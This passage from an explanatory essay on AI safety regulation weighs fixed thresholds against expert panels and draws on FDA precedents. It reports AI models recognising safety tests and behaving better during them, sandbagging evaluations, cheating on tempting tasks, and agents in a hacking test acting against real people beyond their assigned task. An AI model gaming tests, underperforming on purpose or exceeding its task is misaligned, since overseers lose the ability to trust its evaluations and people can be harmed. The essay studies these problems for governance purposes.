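A series of small choices can also shift a conclusion towards release. Suppose an impartial panel would put the probability of danger at 2.5%, and the rule requires safeguards above 1%. The company's panel makes five debatable choices, such as discounting one expert or excluding one odd result, and each cuts the odds of danger by a fifth. Together they multiply the odds by 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the panel reports 0.8%. Each choice might be defensible by itself. McCaslin and colleagues note that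 teams often do this work under intense time pressure before a commercial launch, which leaves little time to check the combined effect of the choices.

### A number against a promise

Larsen and colleagues hold that a limit on perplexity can be gamed, but less easily than a company's promise that "we'll write a viable safety case", because the limit involves a concrete metric. That seems right about promises, since a company that commits to a future safety case usually also decides later what counts as viable, and can meet the commitment with a weak document. To cheat on perplexity, it has to manipulate the model or the test, and an auditor with access can look for the manipulation and recalculate the figure.

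The metric compares less favourably with judgement when the safety case already exists and outside critics have the underlying evidence. A developer facing a published line also knows exactly how much to shade its result, as the developers of models C and D found, but doesn't know how much would be enough to satisfy an independent panel. However, an auditor who catches a doctored loss figure has found a violation, whereas an auditor who thinks a panel was too generous only has a difference of opinion.

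### Models that recognise tests

*Sandbagging* is when a model deliberately performs below its ability in an evaluation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary failure and from refusing a request for safety reasons. Much of the research uses models instructed or trained to hide an ability, so that researchers know what there is to find. In some controlled experiments, models have also underperformed without being explicitly told to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, underperforms on safety research tasks, though this is different from failing a test of dangerous ability.

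A model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently during it, and such recognition is becoming common. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to near American levels within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

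Anthropic looks for awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity as well as in its written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Internal evidence connected this awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

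cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of audits but never in the 43% where awareness shapes its choices. Its rate in the remaining audits is then 2 / 0.57, or 3.5%, and that might be the better guide to real use. If awareness makes no difference, 2% is right. Assessors can't correct for an effect of unknown size and sign.

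The evidence on direction is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the task began with a sentence saying that it was part of a behaviour benchmark. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next best model, Opus 5.5. But after only a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 exploit weak grading about equally often. If so, most of Fable 5.2's apparent improvement came from recognising that it was being tested.

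OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose substantially improved its results, while telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had some of the largest gaps. A poor result may therefore mean only that a model misunderstood what the testers wanted.

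A model that hides its ability undermines both approaches because both use the same test results. Under a bright line, a model that hides enough of its ability falls below the limit and escapes safeguards. A panel may mistake the effects of one hidden ability for several independent signs of safety, though it can also consider internal evidence and behaviour in real use if the developer shares them. Pretraining loss is probably less vulnerable than either approach, since developers calculate it before they train the model to behave as an assistant.

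Some safety cases rely on a model failing tests. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposes testing whether a model can work out its circumstances and get round oversight. It argues that a model that fails is very likely unable to scheme successfully once in use, and it applies this argument to recent Gemini models. The argument is reasonable for models that are plainly weak at both tasks. The test is least reliable for models closer to the danger point, where it matters most, because a model capable of scheming might fail on purpose.

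Methods for detecting deliberate underperformance are still crude. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from psychologists who check whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on a test of 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. A score of 10 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests, and suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Small language models told to underperform instead favoured particular answer positions. A model that always picks the second option scores about 25, the same as one that knows nothing. Other researchers have recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model's internal workings, a method that does not rely on the model hiding them clumsily.

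### How well the remedies work

Keeping test questions secret, or replacing them regularly, prevents a developer from training on them and keeps the answers off the internet. Developers already keep many of their dangerous-capability tests private, but they can still see the questions themselves and have the strongest reason to game them, so an outside body would have to hold the questions instead. Replacing questions also adds noise to the scores. If each version has 200 questions, the difference between a model's scores on two versions has a standard error of about five percentage points when the scores are near 50%, so a developer that narrowly failed could plausibly blame the new questions. Neither secrecy nor replacement helps much against a model that recognises tests by their general style.

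Outside evaluators are the most developed remedy, and their record is mixed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that agents in one of its hacking tests took sustained action against real people, beyond their assigned task. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, and it could resume most of its work. Regulators that depend on one such body can lose their independent check for weeks. Tighter controls may also make a test less like a real attack and easier for a model to recognise.

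Evaluators who work inside a company could examine the training code and the untested models, where the easier ways to manipulate loss would leave traces. Apollo Research has announced a pilot of such evaluations with OpenAI. The pilot will have to show that evaluators can get what they ask for when what they find might delay a release.

Using several measures makes gaming harder if each requires a different trick. Under Kaplan's plan, a company that doctored its loss would still have a high score on the capability index. One that tested its model weakly would lower its index score but leave its loss unchanged, and its staff would still get a great deal of research done with the model. An unusual mismatch between the measures could prompt an audit. The protection is weaker where one trick affects several measures, as when a model underperforms on every test it recognises. More limits also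 produce more false alarms. If each of four independent limits wrongly stops 5% of harmless models, together they stop about 19%. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of the figures, but no common limit yet gives either company a reason to distort them, so this remedy hasn't been properly tested.

Reporting standards deal with selective reporting more directly. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to write STREAM, a checklist for reports on tests of chemical and biological ability. Outsiders can use it to grade a developer's report. The table shows how some of STREAM's questions relate to the methods described above.

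| Method of gaming | What STREAM asks a developer to report | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak testing | The exact model version, active safeguards and elicitation methods | Describe a weak method accurately |
| Reporting the best run | The number of runs, typical scores and uncertainty | Leave a whole test out of the report |
| Convenient graders | Who the graders were and how often they agreed | Openly choose sympathetic ones |
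| Reinterpreting results | What result would count as dangerous, and whether the developer registered it in advance | Choose an undemanding mark |
| Drift towards release | Time allowed for interpretation, and notable disagreements | Call a disagreement minor |

STREAM covers how well tests are reported, not how good they are, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test. The standard would still make many kinds of gaming visible. McCaslin and colleagues point out that medicine and the social sciences benefited from similar standards.

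Vaccaro and colleagues would also change what counts as a reassuring result. A developer could no longer rely on finding "no significant difference", and would need enough data to show that any effect was smaller than a limit set in advance. A trial with 20 people in each group would almost never meet that standard, so a company that wanted to release its model would have a reason to run a bigger one. They also want national AI institutes to keep a secure register where developers file their plans before collecting data. Under STREAM, developers show test details that are too dangerous to publish to an independent body, which then states publicly that it has seen them.

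## Who can predict and check the decision

When an independent body says it has seen test details too dangerous to publish, everyone else has to take its word for what it saw. Supporters of bright lines think a fixed number avoids much of this problem, because a developer can work out in advance what it will have to do if it gets a given result, and anyone with the measurement can check afterwards whether it did. They think a panel offers neither advantage, because nobody knows its decision until it has made one.

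### Giving a law its content before or after the fact

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. With a rule, such as a speed limit, lawmakers work out what the law requires before people act. With a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, a judge works most of it out afterwards, for the case at hand. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, but drivers can then look it up and judges can apply it easily. Under a standard, every driver has to guess how a court would rule, and every court has to work out the answer again.

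Rules therefore save money when the same conduct recurs often. Suppose setting a threshold for biological capability costs $9 million in trials and expert work, and applying it costs $50,000 per model. A case-by-case assessment needs no such preparation but costs $300,000 per model. The threshold saves $250,000 per model, so it pays for itself after 36 models.

If 20 models a year need a decision, a line takes about 22 months to recover its cost, and a line in AI may not last that long. Completing the simulated 32-step network attack distinguished the strongest models for only a few months of 2026. A biological line that lasted nine months would apply to 15 models and lose money. Decisions about whether a model needs an assessment at all are far more frequent, perhaps a thousand a year, so a rule for them recovers its cost almost immediately. This is a good reason to use compute to select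 models for assessment, even if no number is good enough for the decision that follows.

These sums leave out the harm from a mass-casualty attack or from holding back a very useful model, either of which would far outweigh a few million dollars. Another advantage of rules, according to Kaplow, is that people are more likely to obey the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. That advantage is smaller for a handful of rich companies with large legal departments.

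Timing matters more when harm is irreversible. Courts can develop the law of careless driving one crash at a time, because each judgment guides later drivers. If the first case is a catastrophe, that guidance comes too late, so somebody has to decide what is acceptable before the model is in use. This decision doesn't require a numerical threshold, since a panel that weighs the evidence before release also acts before the harm. But the panel cannot assure a developer, before an expensive training run, that it will be able to sell the resulting model.

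People often complain that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when that detail is set, and the complaint is mostly about a lack of detail. Legislators could write a detailed rule with different thresholds for downloadable models, models behind filters and models for vetted users. This rule would fit the danger better than a single number and be just as predictable to anyone with the measurements, but legislators would have to know enough to write it.

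Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, doubt that regulators know enough yet to write specific rules. They recommend that governments start with broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, closely supervise how developers follow them, and quickly build up their own expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. Their advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are new and that developers are best placed to improve them. Supervision is essential because without it developers would decide for themselves what the principles require. California's law gives companies more flexibility than supervision, since it lets them write their own thresholds without state approval.

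### Whether the companies' lines have held

A bright line helps outsiders predict a decision only if it stays fixed and the company acts on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept. Most companies hedged important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

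Such wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell later whether it kept a commitment. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. They scored documents rather than conduct, and a company with a vague policy may still behave well. But outsiders have little besides these documents from which to predict its behaviour.

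Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record, having been published in September 2023, before any rival had such a framework. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts eleven companies that have since followed. The early versions set out the safeguards required at each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause if a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready. In May 2025, when the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the next level, it put the required safeguards in place.

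Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause and removed hacking as a category. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, which now include much of what Anthropic had previously required of itself. The company's own commitments centre on a roadmap of safety goals and on regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases.

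Anthropic's reasons were that the capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not meet some of the most demanding requirements alone. The last reason is the most awkward for supporters of bright lines. A company that draws a line it can't realistically keep to must eventually either stop while its rivals continue or move the line, and it will probably prefer to move it.

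GovAI thought it better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, though any benefit would depend on how the company carried out the change and how others reacted. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a harsher statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the abandoned commitments, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. They have a point, since a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that happened. The newer policy probably describes the company's intentions more accurately, but nobody can tell from it which result would make Anthropic stop.

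Not every revision loosened the policy. In April, Anthropic changed it to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4. Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes, which helps because, as Stelling and colleagues note, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without a log and reasons for the changes.

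OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both allow the company's safeguards to depend on what other developers do. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, must announce the change, and must stay more protective than the other developer. The capability threshold stays the same, and only the safeguards required after crossing it change. Under Google DeepMind's looser clause, its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without protections, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

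Anterola and colleagues say OpenAI's approach derives from the concept of *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what other models already make possible. The concept is reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But anyone predicting what OpenAI will do at its own threshold must also predict what its least careful competitor will do. If each company may loosen its safeguards when another does, one careless release could lead several others to loosen theirs.

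### A threshold of two, and an estimate of 1.97

Informed readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for AI-driven research, even though the threshold contains a number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 wording as requiring an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress, relative to the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause.

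Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which the evaluator METR could read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

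METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment and no access to the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already met it.

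Attributing the speed-up to AI caused further difficulty. METR guessed in November that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the rate of progress doubled, AI alone would have raised it to only 1.8 times the original rate. That satisfies the clause if AI need only account for most of the doubling, but not if it must account for all of it. Both readings are reasonable, so a developer that wanted to delay the consequences could choose the stricter one.

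### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company cannot publish everything its judgement rests on, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes giving evaluators access similar to employees', so that they can study the private material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

METR reviewed Anthropic's AI progress from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment and controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact anything not already public. According to Brinsa, the team did not ask for or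 receive access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. With other developers' models included, the estimate was 1.4.

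METR also had to weigh informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run.

The public can't follow the rest of the reasoning. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list the redacted material but not describe it. The list included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even the people who saw this material found much of it open to several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might have read it differently,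 and outsiders can't check whether that is so.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report worth having even with them. He also backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A legislature or regulator could then read the evidence without the company's permission, and it would stay hidden from competitors.

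METR depends on that permission. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. None of this has obviously made METR timid. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

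An evaluator with good access can therefore check a composite judgement and publicly disagree with it, but everyone else can check only whether the evaluator seems competent and independent. A bright line would make outsiders less dependent on those with access. If the rule were a doubling on the index, outsiders could recalculate the 1.9 from published scores, but they would still rely on the company for the scores of unreleased models. The regulator would also have to fix the method of analysis in advance, because the result can be well below or well above the line depending on the method.

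### Formulas against experts

Even where outsiders can see all the evidence, experts may weigh it inconsistently. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained professionals with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a parolee would reoffend. In almost all of them, the formula did at least as well.

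*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology, found a similar result. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were clearly more accurate in 63 studies and clearly less accurate in 8, with little difference in the other 65. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person concerned, which should worry a panel that gives great weight to a red-teamer's impressions. A person may also give the same fact different weight on different days, which a formula cannot do.

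In all these studies, researchers knew the outcomes, such as which patients had recovered, so they could fit the weights and count the errors. Nobody has a comparable record of which AI models did and did not contribute to a catastrophe. In the invented case of the virology model, two reasonable sets of weights led to opposite decisions, and no data could show which set was better. The formula would still give the same decision whenever the evidence was the same, but that decision could be wrong each time.

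The psychologist Robyn Dawes found in 1979 that formulas with equal weights often predict nearly as well as carefully fitted ones, provided that experts choose sensible inputs. This suggests that the exact weights matter less, but setting the cut-off still requires either data on outcomes or an estimate of how probable danger is at each total score.

Researchers can observe the outcomes of some smaller questions, such as whether novices finish a laboratory task, whether a monitor catches a staged theft, or whether users get round a filter within a month of release. Assessors could write down probabilities for these events, and a regulator could compare their accuracy with a formula's. If the formula did better, the regulator could use it for those parts of the assessment and leave people to judge how likely laboratory success is to lead to catastrophe. The regulator could also give the same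 files to two panels and see how often they agree, as toxicologists have done.

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula, for example when it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight but they know he has just broken his leg. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was evidence of this kind, which no formula based on test scores would have included. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often. Anthropic's assessors overruled a score in much the same way when they explained why Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons despite beating the mark on the RNA task, and there is still no outcome that could show whether they were right.

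### Who has to prove it

When neither a test nor a panel can settle whether a model is dangerous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill in Congress that would put the burden on the government. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require evaluators to be licensed. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

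If the court required the government to show that catastrophe was more likely than not, the usual standard in American civil cases, a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous would stay on sale. Blocking it would do less expected harm, because on the illustrative figures used earlier, blocking is the better choice once the probability of danger passes about 17%. If the developer instead had to show that the probability was below 17%, the same evidence would keep the model off the market.

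A panel and a bright line would treat that model the same way if both reflected the same burden of proof. Both would let it through if a model could be stopped only when danger was more likely than not. If the burden were instead on the developer, with the line set at the score where danger reaches 17%, both would stop it. Legislators who debate tests and panels but leave the burden of proof to be settled later may be focusing on the less important choice.

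It could be harder to prove that a harm is imminent than that it would be catastrophic. Tests show what a model could help someone do, but rarely whether anyone is about to do it. A government that could prove beyond doubt that a model would help a novice make a virus might still lose its case because it knew of no plot to make one. It would also have to rely on evidence held mostly by the developer. METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and could not publish most of the evidence it found persuasive. Courts often place the burden of proof on the side with better access to the facts, which here is plainly the developer.

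The argument for making the government prove its case is that a ban is drastic. An official who could block models on suspicion alone might use that power to punish a company or protect its rival, and the public would lose a useful product. A developer may also be unable to prove that a danger is absent. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 failed attempts, and no amount of testing rules out a method that the testers never thought of.

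These objections apply much less to safeguards, which cost far less than a ban. A law could require the developer to show that a model does not need safeguards, as Anthropic's policy required when the company released Claude Opus 4. To ban a model, the government would have to justify the ban, but the law could let it do so by showing a substantial probability of catastrophe rather than an imminent one. The law could also give the court and the regulator the unredacted evidence.

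## Fixed lines in food and drug safety law

American food and drug law already puts the burden of proof on the company. Before selling a new drug or putting a new dye in food, a company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with evidence that the product is safe and, for a drug, that it works. Since the 1950s, Congress and the regulators have set several fixed lines for when that evidence is good enough. Four have been in use long enough to show where a bright line helps and where it goes wrong.

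### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, bars the FDA from treating a food additive as safe if it causes cancer when people or animals eat it. Congress passed a similar clause for colour additives in 1960. Neither clause makes an exception for small doses, so one convincing set of animal results is enough for a ban.

Scientists in the 1950s knew that some chemicals caused cancer but had no reliable way to calculate a safe dose. Animal tests cannot measure small risks directly. A test on 50 rats would almost certainly miss an additive that gave cancer to one animal in 10,000, so toxicologists feed the rats very large doses and estimate what smaller ones would do. Suppose a daily dose of 1,000 mg per kilogram of body weight gives tumours to an extra 10% of rats, and people eat 0.1 mg per kilogram. The human risk is 1 in 100,000 if risk falls in proportion to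 dose, but zero if the chemical causes tumours only above some high dose. Congress avoided having to choose between these estimates by banning the additive in either case.

The FDA later tried to exempt trivial risks. It had estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one cosmetic dye, Orange No. 17, at no more than one in 19 billion. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the dye was still illegal, because Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid".

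Saccharin was a harder case because people wanted it. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in male rats given very high doses. It was then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, and people with diabetes were among those who protested. Congress suspended the ban within months, required a warning label instead, and kept extending the suspension. Researchers later found that high doses of saccharin form irritating deposits in rats' urine, a process that does not seem to occur in people, and Congress dropped the warning label in 2000. Without the suspension, the clause would have led to a ban based on a false alarm.

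Pesticides posed a wider problem, because the law treated some residues in processed food as additives. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to allow residues with a negligible cancer risk, but a second appeals court ruled in 1992 that it could not. Because the clause covered only cancer, it could also keep a slightly carcinogenic new fungicide off the market while farmers went on using an older one that was more dangerous overall. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause. The agency now has to find a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from people's total exposure, with extra protection for children.

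The clause still applies to additives and dyes, and in January 2025 the FDA used it to ban Red No. 3 from food and swallowed medicines. The dye had caused thyroid tumours in male rats when it made up as much as 4% of their diet. It caused them by disturbing a hormone, a process that the FDA (2025) stated does not occur in humans. Tests on female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs found no cancer.

FDA's *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), the order that imposed the ban, estimates that the most exposed people consume 0.25 mg of the dye per kilogram of body weight a day. The dose at which rats showed no relevant hormonal effect was 35.8 mg per kilogram, 143 times as much. The order gives the margin as 210-fold, which does not match these doses. The agency concluded that the dye met the ordinary safety standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm, but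 banned it as a matter of law. Toxicologists using the weight-of-evidence method, which considers all the studies together, would normally count the human and mouse data against the rat data. The FDA explained that, under the clause, the negative findings could not outweigh the positive ones.

The order also shows that a strict line leaves little room for argument, since anyone who accepted the rat studies could have predicted the result. Manufacturers objected that the dye does not damage DNA and that the rats' doses were too high, and one commenter asked for an expert committee. The FDA answered the scientific points but refused the committee, saying that the finding about rats did not call for scientific judgement.

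Although the rule had no exceptions, nobody could have predicted when the food ban would come, because that depended on the FDA enforcing the rule. The FDA had already concluded in 1990 that the dye caused cancer in rats, and it ended the dye's use in cosmetics that year. It left the dye in food for another 35 years and acted only after campaigners filed a petition in 2022.

The ban on Red No. 3 probably prevents few cancers, if any. Complying with it is also fairly cheap, because the dye only adds colour, manufacturers can use another, and they have until January 2027 to change foods and January 2028 to change medicines. Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization for the Use of FD&C Red No. 3* (2025), from a law firm, notes that other countries still allow some uses. A regulator can tolerate a rule with many false alarms when each one means reformulating some sweets. A false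 alarm over saccharin in 1977 would have done much more harm, because it had no good substitute.

### Ten milliseconds in a heart tracing

The heart muscle has to recharge electrically between beats. The *QT interval* on an electrocardiogram runs from the start of the electrical discharge to the end of the recharge. It lasts about 400 milliseconds, and researchers correct it for heart rate to get the QTc. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, which occasionally triggers torsade de pointes, a fast, irregular heart rhythm that can be fatal.

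Companies withdrew several widely used drugs for this reason between 1997 and 2000, including the hay fever treatment terfenadine and the heartburn treatment cisapride. Trials before approval were unlikely to catch the problem. If a drug causes torsade in one user in 50,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 6% chance of including even one case. Regulators needed a proxy they could measure in a small trial, and chose the QT interval.

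The line comes from *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), known as E14. It is a guideline from the ICH, through which regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on common technical guidelines. E14 recommends a "thorough QT study", usually in healthy volunteers. *Should You Run a Dedicated TQT Study*, from a company that runs such trials, describes the standard design as having four groups. One group takes a placebo, one takes a positive control, and the other two normally take the drug, one at its usual dose and one at a much higher dose.

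The positive control is a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly. If the trial fails to detect its effect, a clean result for the new drug means little. In an AI evaluation, a model known to have the dangerous ability could serve the same purpose.

Researchers compare the drug with the placebo at several times after the dose and take the time with the largest average difference. They then calculate

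upper bound = average increase in QTc + 1.645 × standard error

The drug passes if the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is below 10 milliseconds. The table gives four invented trials.

| Largest average increase | Standard error | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 2 ms | 6.3 ms | Pass |
| 6 ms | 2 ms | 9.3 ms | Pass |
| 6 ms | 3 ms | 10.9 ms | Fail |
| 8 ms | 2 ms | 11.3 ms | Fail |

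The second and third trials found the same increase, but the third was less precise. To reduce the third trial's standard error to 2 milliseconds, the company would need about 2.25 times as many volunteers. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to run precise trials, whereas a rule based only on the average could pass a drug because a small trial happened to find a low one. E14 sets the level of concern at a true increase of around 5 milliseconds, because drugs below that level did not appear to cause torsade. The 10-millisecond bound leaves room for error around that figure.

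A drug that fails can still be approved, but the company normally has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials, and the FDA weighs the results against the drug's benefits. The line had a larger effect earlier in development, where companies began screening compounds for signs that they might lengthen the interval and dropped many that showed them. Researchers who proposed reforms in the following decade credited the guideline with ending the run of withdrawals, but thought it had also kept some useful drugs from patients. Nobody can count the useful drugs that companies abandoned before testing them in people.

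Those researchers had good reason for concern, because a longer QT interval does not always lead to torsade. Ranolazine, a treatment for angina, lengthens the interval but rarely causes torsade, apparently because its other effects on heart cells offset the risk. A strict ban at 10 milliseconds would have treated ranolazine the same way as terfenadine.

The test also tends to produce false alarms because it uses the highest of several averages. Suppose a drug lengthens the interval by 5 milliseconds at each of eight times, and the average measured at each time has an independent standard error of 2 milliseconds. The highest of the eight averages will typically be about 7.8, which gives an upper bound of 11.1, so the drug fails. Averages from the same volunteers are not independent, so the real bias is smaller.

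In a revision by ICH (2015), regulators accepted another analysis that avoids this. Researchers fit a curve to all the readings, showing how the QTc changes with the drug's concentration in the blood, and use it to estimate the effect at the highest concentration patients are likely to reach. The upper bound of that estimate must still be below 10 milliseconds. Because the analysis uses every reading, companies can often rely on early trials they were running anyway.

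In 2022 regulators went further and adopted an integrated assessment. It took effect in Europe on 27 August, according to EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022), and the American version is FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2022). Companies can now combine the human data with two kinds of laboratory evidence. One test checks whether the drug blocks hERG, a channel that helps heart cells recharge, and the other measures the QT interval in animals. If both results are negative, regulators may accept a less complete human study. This helps when a drug is too toxic to give healthy volunteers in high doses, as some cancer treatments are.

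Suppose each laboratory test clears 20% of dangerous drugs and 80% of safe ones. A clean result then cuts the odds that a drug is dangerous to one quarter, and two independent clean results cut them to one sixteenth, which would lower a 10% chance of danger to 0.7%. The real reduction is probably smaller, because a dangerous drug that passes the hERG test for some unusual reason may pass the animal test too. The 10-millisecond bound remains in use, but assessors now consider it alongside other evidence.

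### Heart risk in diabetes drugs

Before 2008, a company that wanted to sell a drug for type 2 diabetes only had to show that it lowered blood sugar (American Medical News, 2009). Blood sugar is a proxy for outcomes that matter more to patients, such as heart attacks, blindness and early death. In 2007, a pooled analysis by Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski found that patients taking rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, had 43% higher odds of a heart attack (95% confidence interval, 3% to 98%).

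FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (December 2008) set two lines for new diabetes drugs. Both apply to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, which is the rate of serious heart and stroke events among patients on the drug divided by the rate among those on a comparison treatment. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The company had to show that the upper end was below 1.8 before approval, and below 1.3 to conclude that the drug did not unacceptably increase heart risk. A drug between the two lines could go on sale if its benefits justified the risk, but the company generally had to run another trial afterwards.

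The upper bound depends heavily on how many heart events the trial records. With two groups of equal size, it is approximately

upper bound = estimated ratio × *e*^(1.96 × 2 / √events)

| Events recorded | Estimated ratio | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.86 | Not enough for approval |
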